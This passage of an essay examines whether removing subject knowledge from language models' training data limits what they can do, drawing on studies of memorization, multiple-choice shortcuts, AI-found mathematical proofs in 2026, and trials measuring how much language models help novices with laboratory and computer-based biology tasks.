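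The order of the subjects fits the distinction between derivable and contingent knowledge very well. The sizes of the gains are less reliable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and most had no special training in reasoning. The one that Yang and colleagues list as a reasoning model gained 4.6 points in biology and medicine and 10.5 in law. Multiple-choice questions about medicine may also test mainly factual recall, while treating a patient involves much inference. Nobody had removed knowledge from these models, so a small gain might partly mean that the model already contained most of the information it needed.

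Language models may differ most from people in where their reasoning comes from. Cattell thought people start with fluid ability and invest it in learning. A language model has no such ability before training, and it learns to reason from the same text that supplies its facts. Removing every document about a subject therefore also removes the worked examples of how specialists think about it. Supplying the facts again in a prompt may not make up for the loss of those examples, which is another reason to be cautious about open-book results on short questions.

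Training can turn memorized answers into more general knowledge. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe models that seem to only memorize their training examples for a long time, then suddenly start solving new ones. The change usually makes the network simpler, as if a rule had replaced a long list of answers. A model that has learned such a rule could lose many of the original examples and still produce their answers. It could not do this for contingent facts, which Beckmann and Queloz treat separately because no rule generates them.

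They also argue that, unlike people, models run many kinds of mechanism side by side, so a crude shortcut and a real grasp of a principle can contribute to the same answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the correct option in a science question with "none of the above", which then became the right choice. A model that had worked out the answer should have chosen "none of the above" when that answer wasn't listed. Removing knowledge from a model like this may remove some shortcuts and leave others, and its score won't show which ones it lost.

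### Proofs and laboratory work

The most impressive AI reasoning in 2026 has been in mathematics, where a model needs no outside facts. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That month, a system built by the company Physical Superintelligence also proved a long-open conjecture about quantum computing on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

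These proofs show how far a model can get by reasoning alone when it has a reliable checker. Like the rules of Go for AlphaGo Zero, the checker lets the model try an idea, find out whether it works and try again without consulting anyone. If a very strong model can derive the knowledge it lacks and easily check each attempt, removing that knowledge may only delay it.

But these models still had their knowledge of mathematics. They had been trained on an enormous amount of it, including work by people who had failed to prove the same conjectures. The proofs therefore show what a strong reasoner can add to a field it knows well. A model trained without any number theory might first have to rediscover more than a century of it. Researchers could test this by filtering one branch of mathematics out of a model's training data and then asking the model to derive that branch's main theorems. A computer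 can check the proofs, so success would be easy to recognize.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models or only the ordinary internet. Over several weeks, the participants attempted practical laboratory tasks that together represented a virology workflow. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core of the workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

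These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on completing the workflow. The results for individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish), 69 per cent of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The models probably helped a little, but they did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

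Language models help novices much more when the work is on a screen. Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave novices written and computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The models in both trials had their knowledge intact, and novices could ask them anything that a textbook would answer. The laboratory group still lacked tacit skill, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them, and the experience to recognize when something was going wrong. Filtering could remove only the help that the models gave, which was large for written problems and apparently small for laboratory work. A written test such as WMDP may therefore exaggerate how much practical ability users lose when a model is filtered.

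Better reasoning would help a novice choose what to try next, but it wouldn't make the cells grow faster. A proof checker can reject a faulty step almost immediately, while someone growing cells may wait days to learn that the cells have died and still not know which of a dozen steps killed them.
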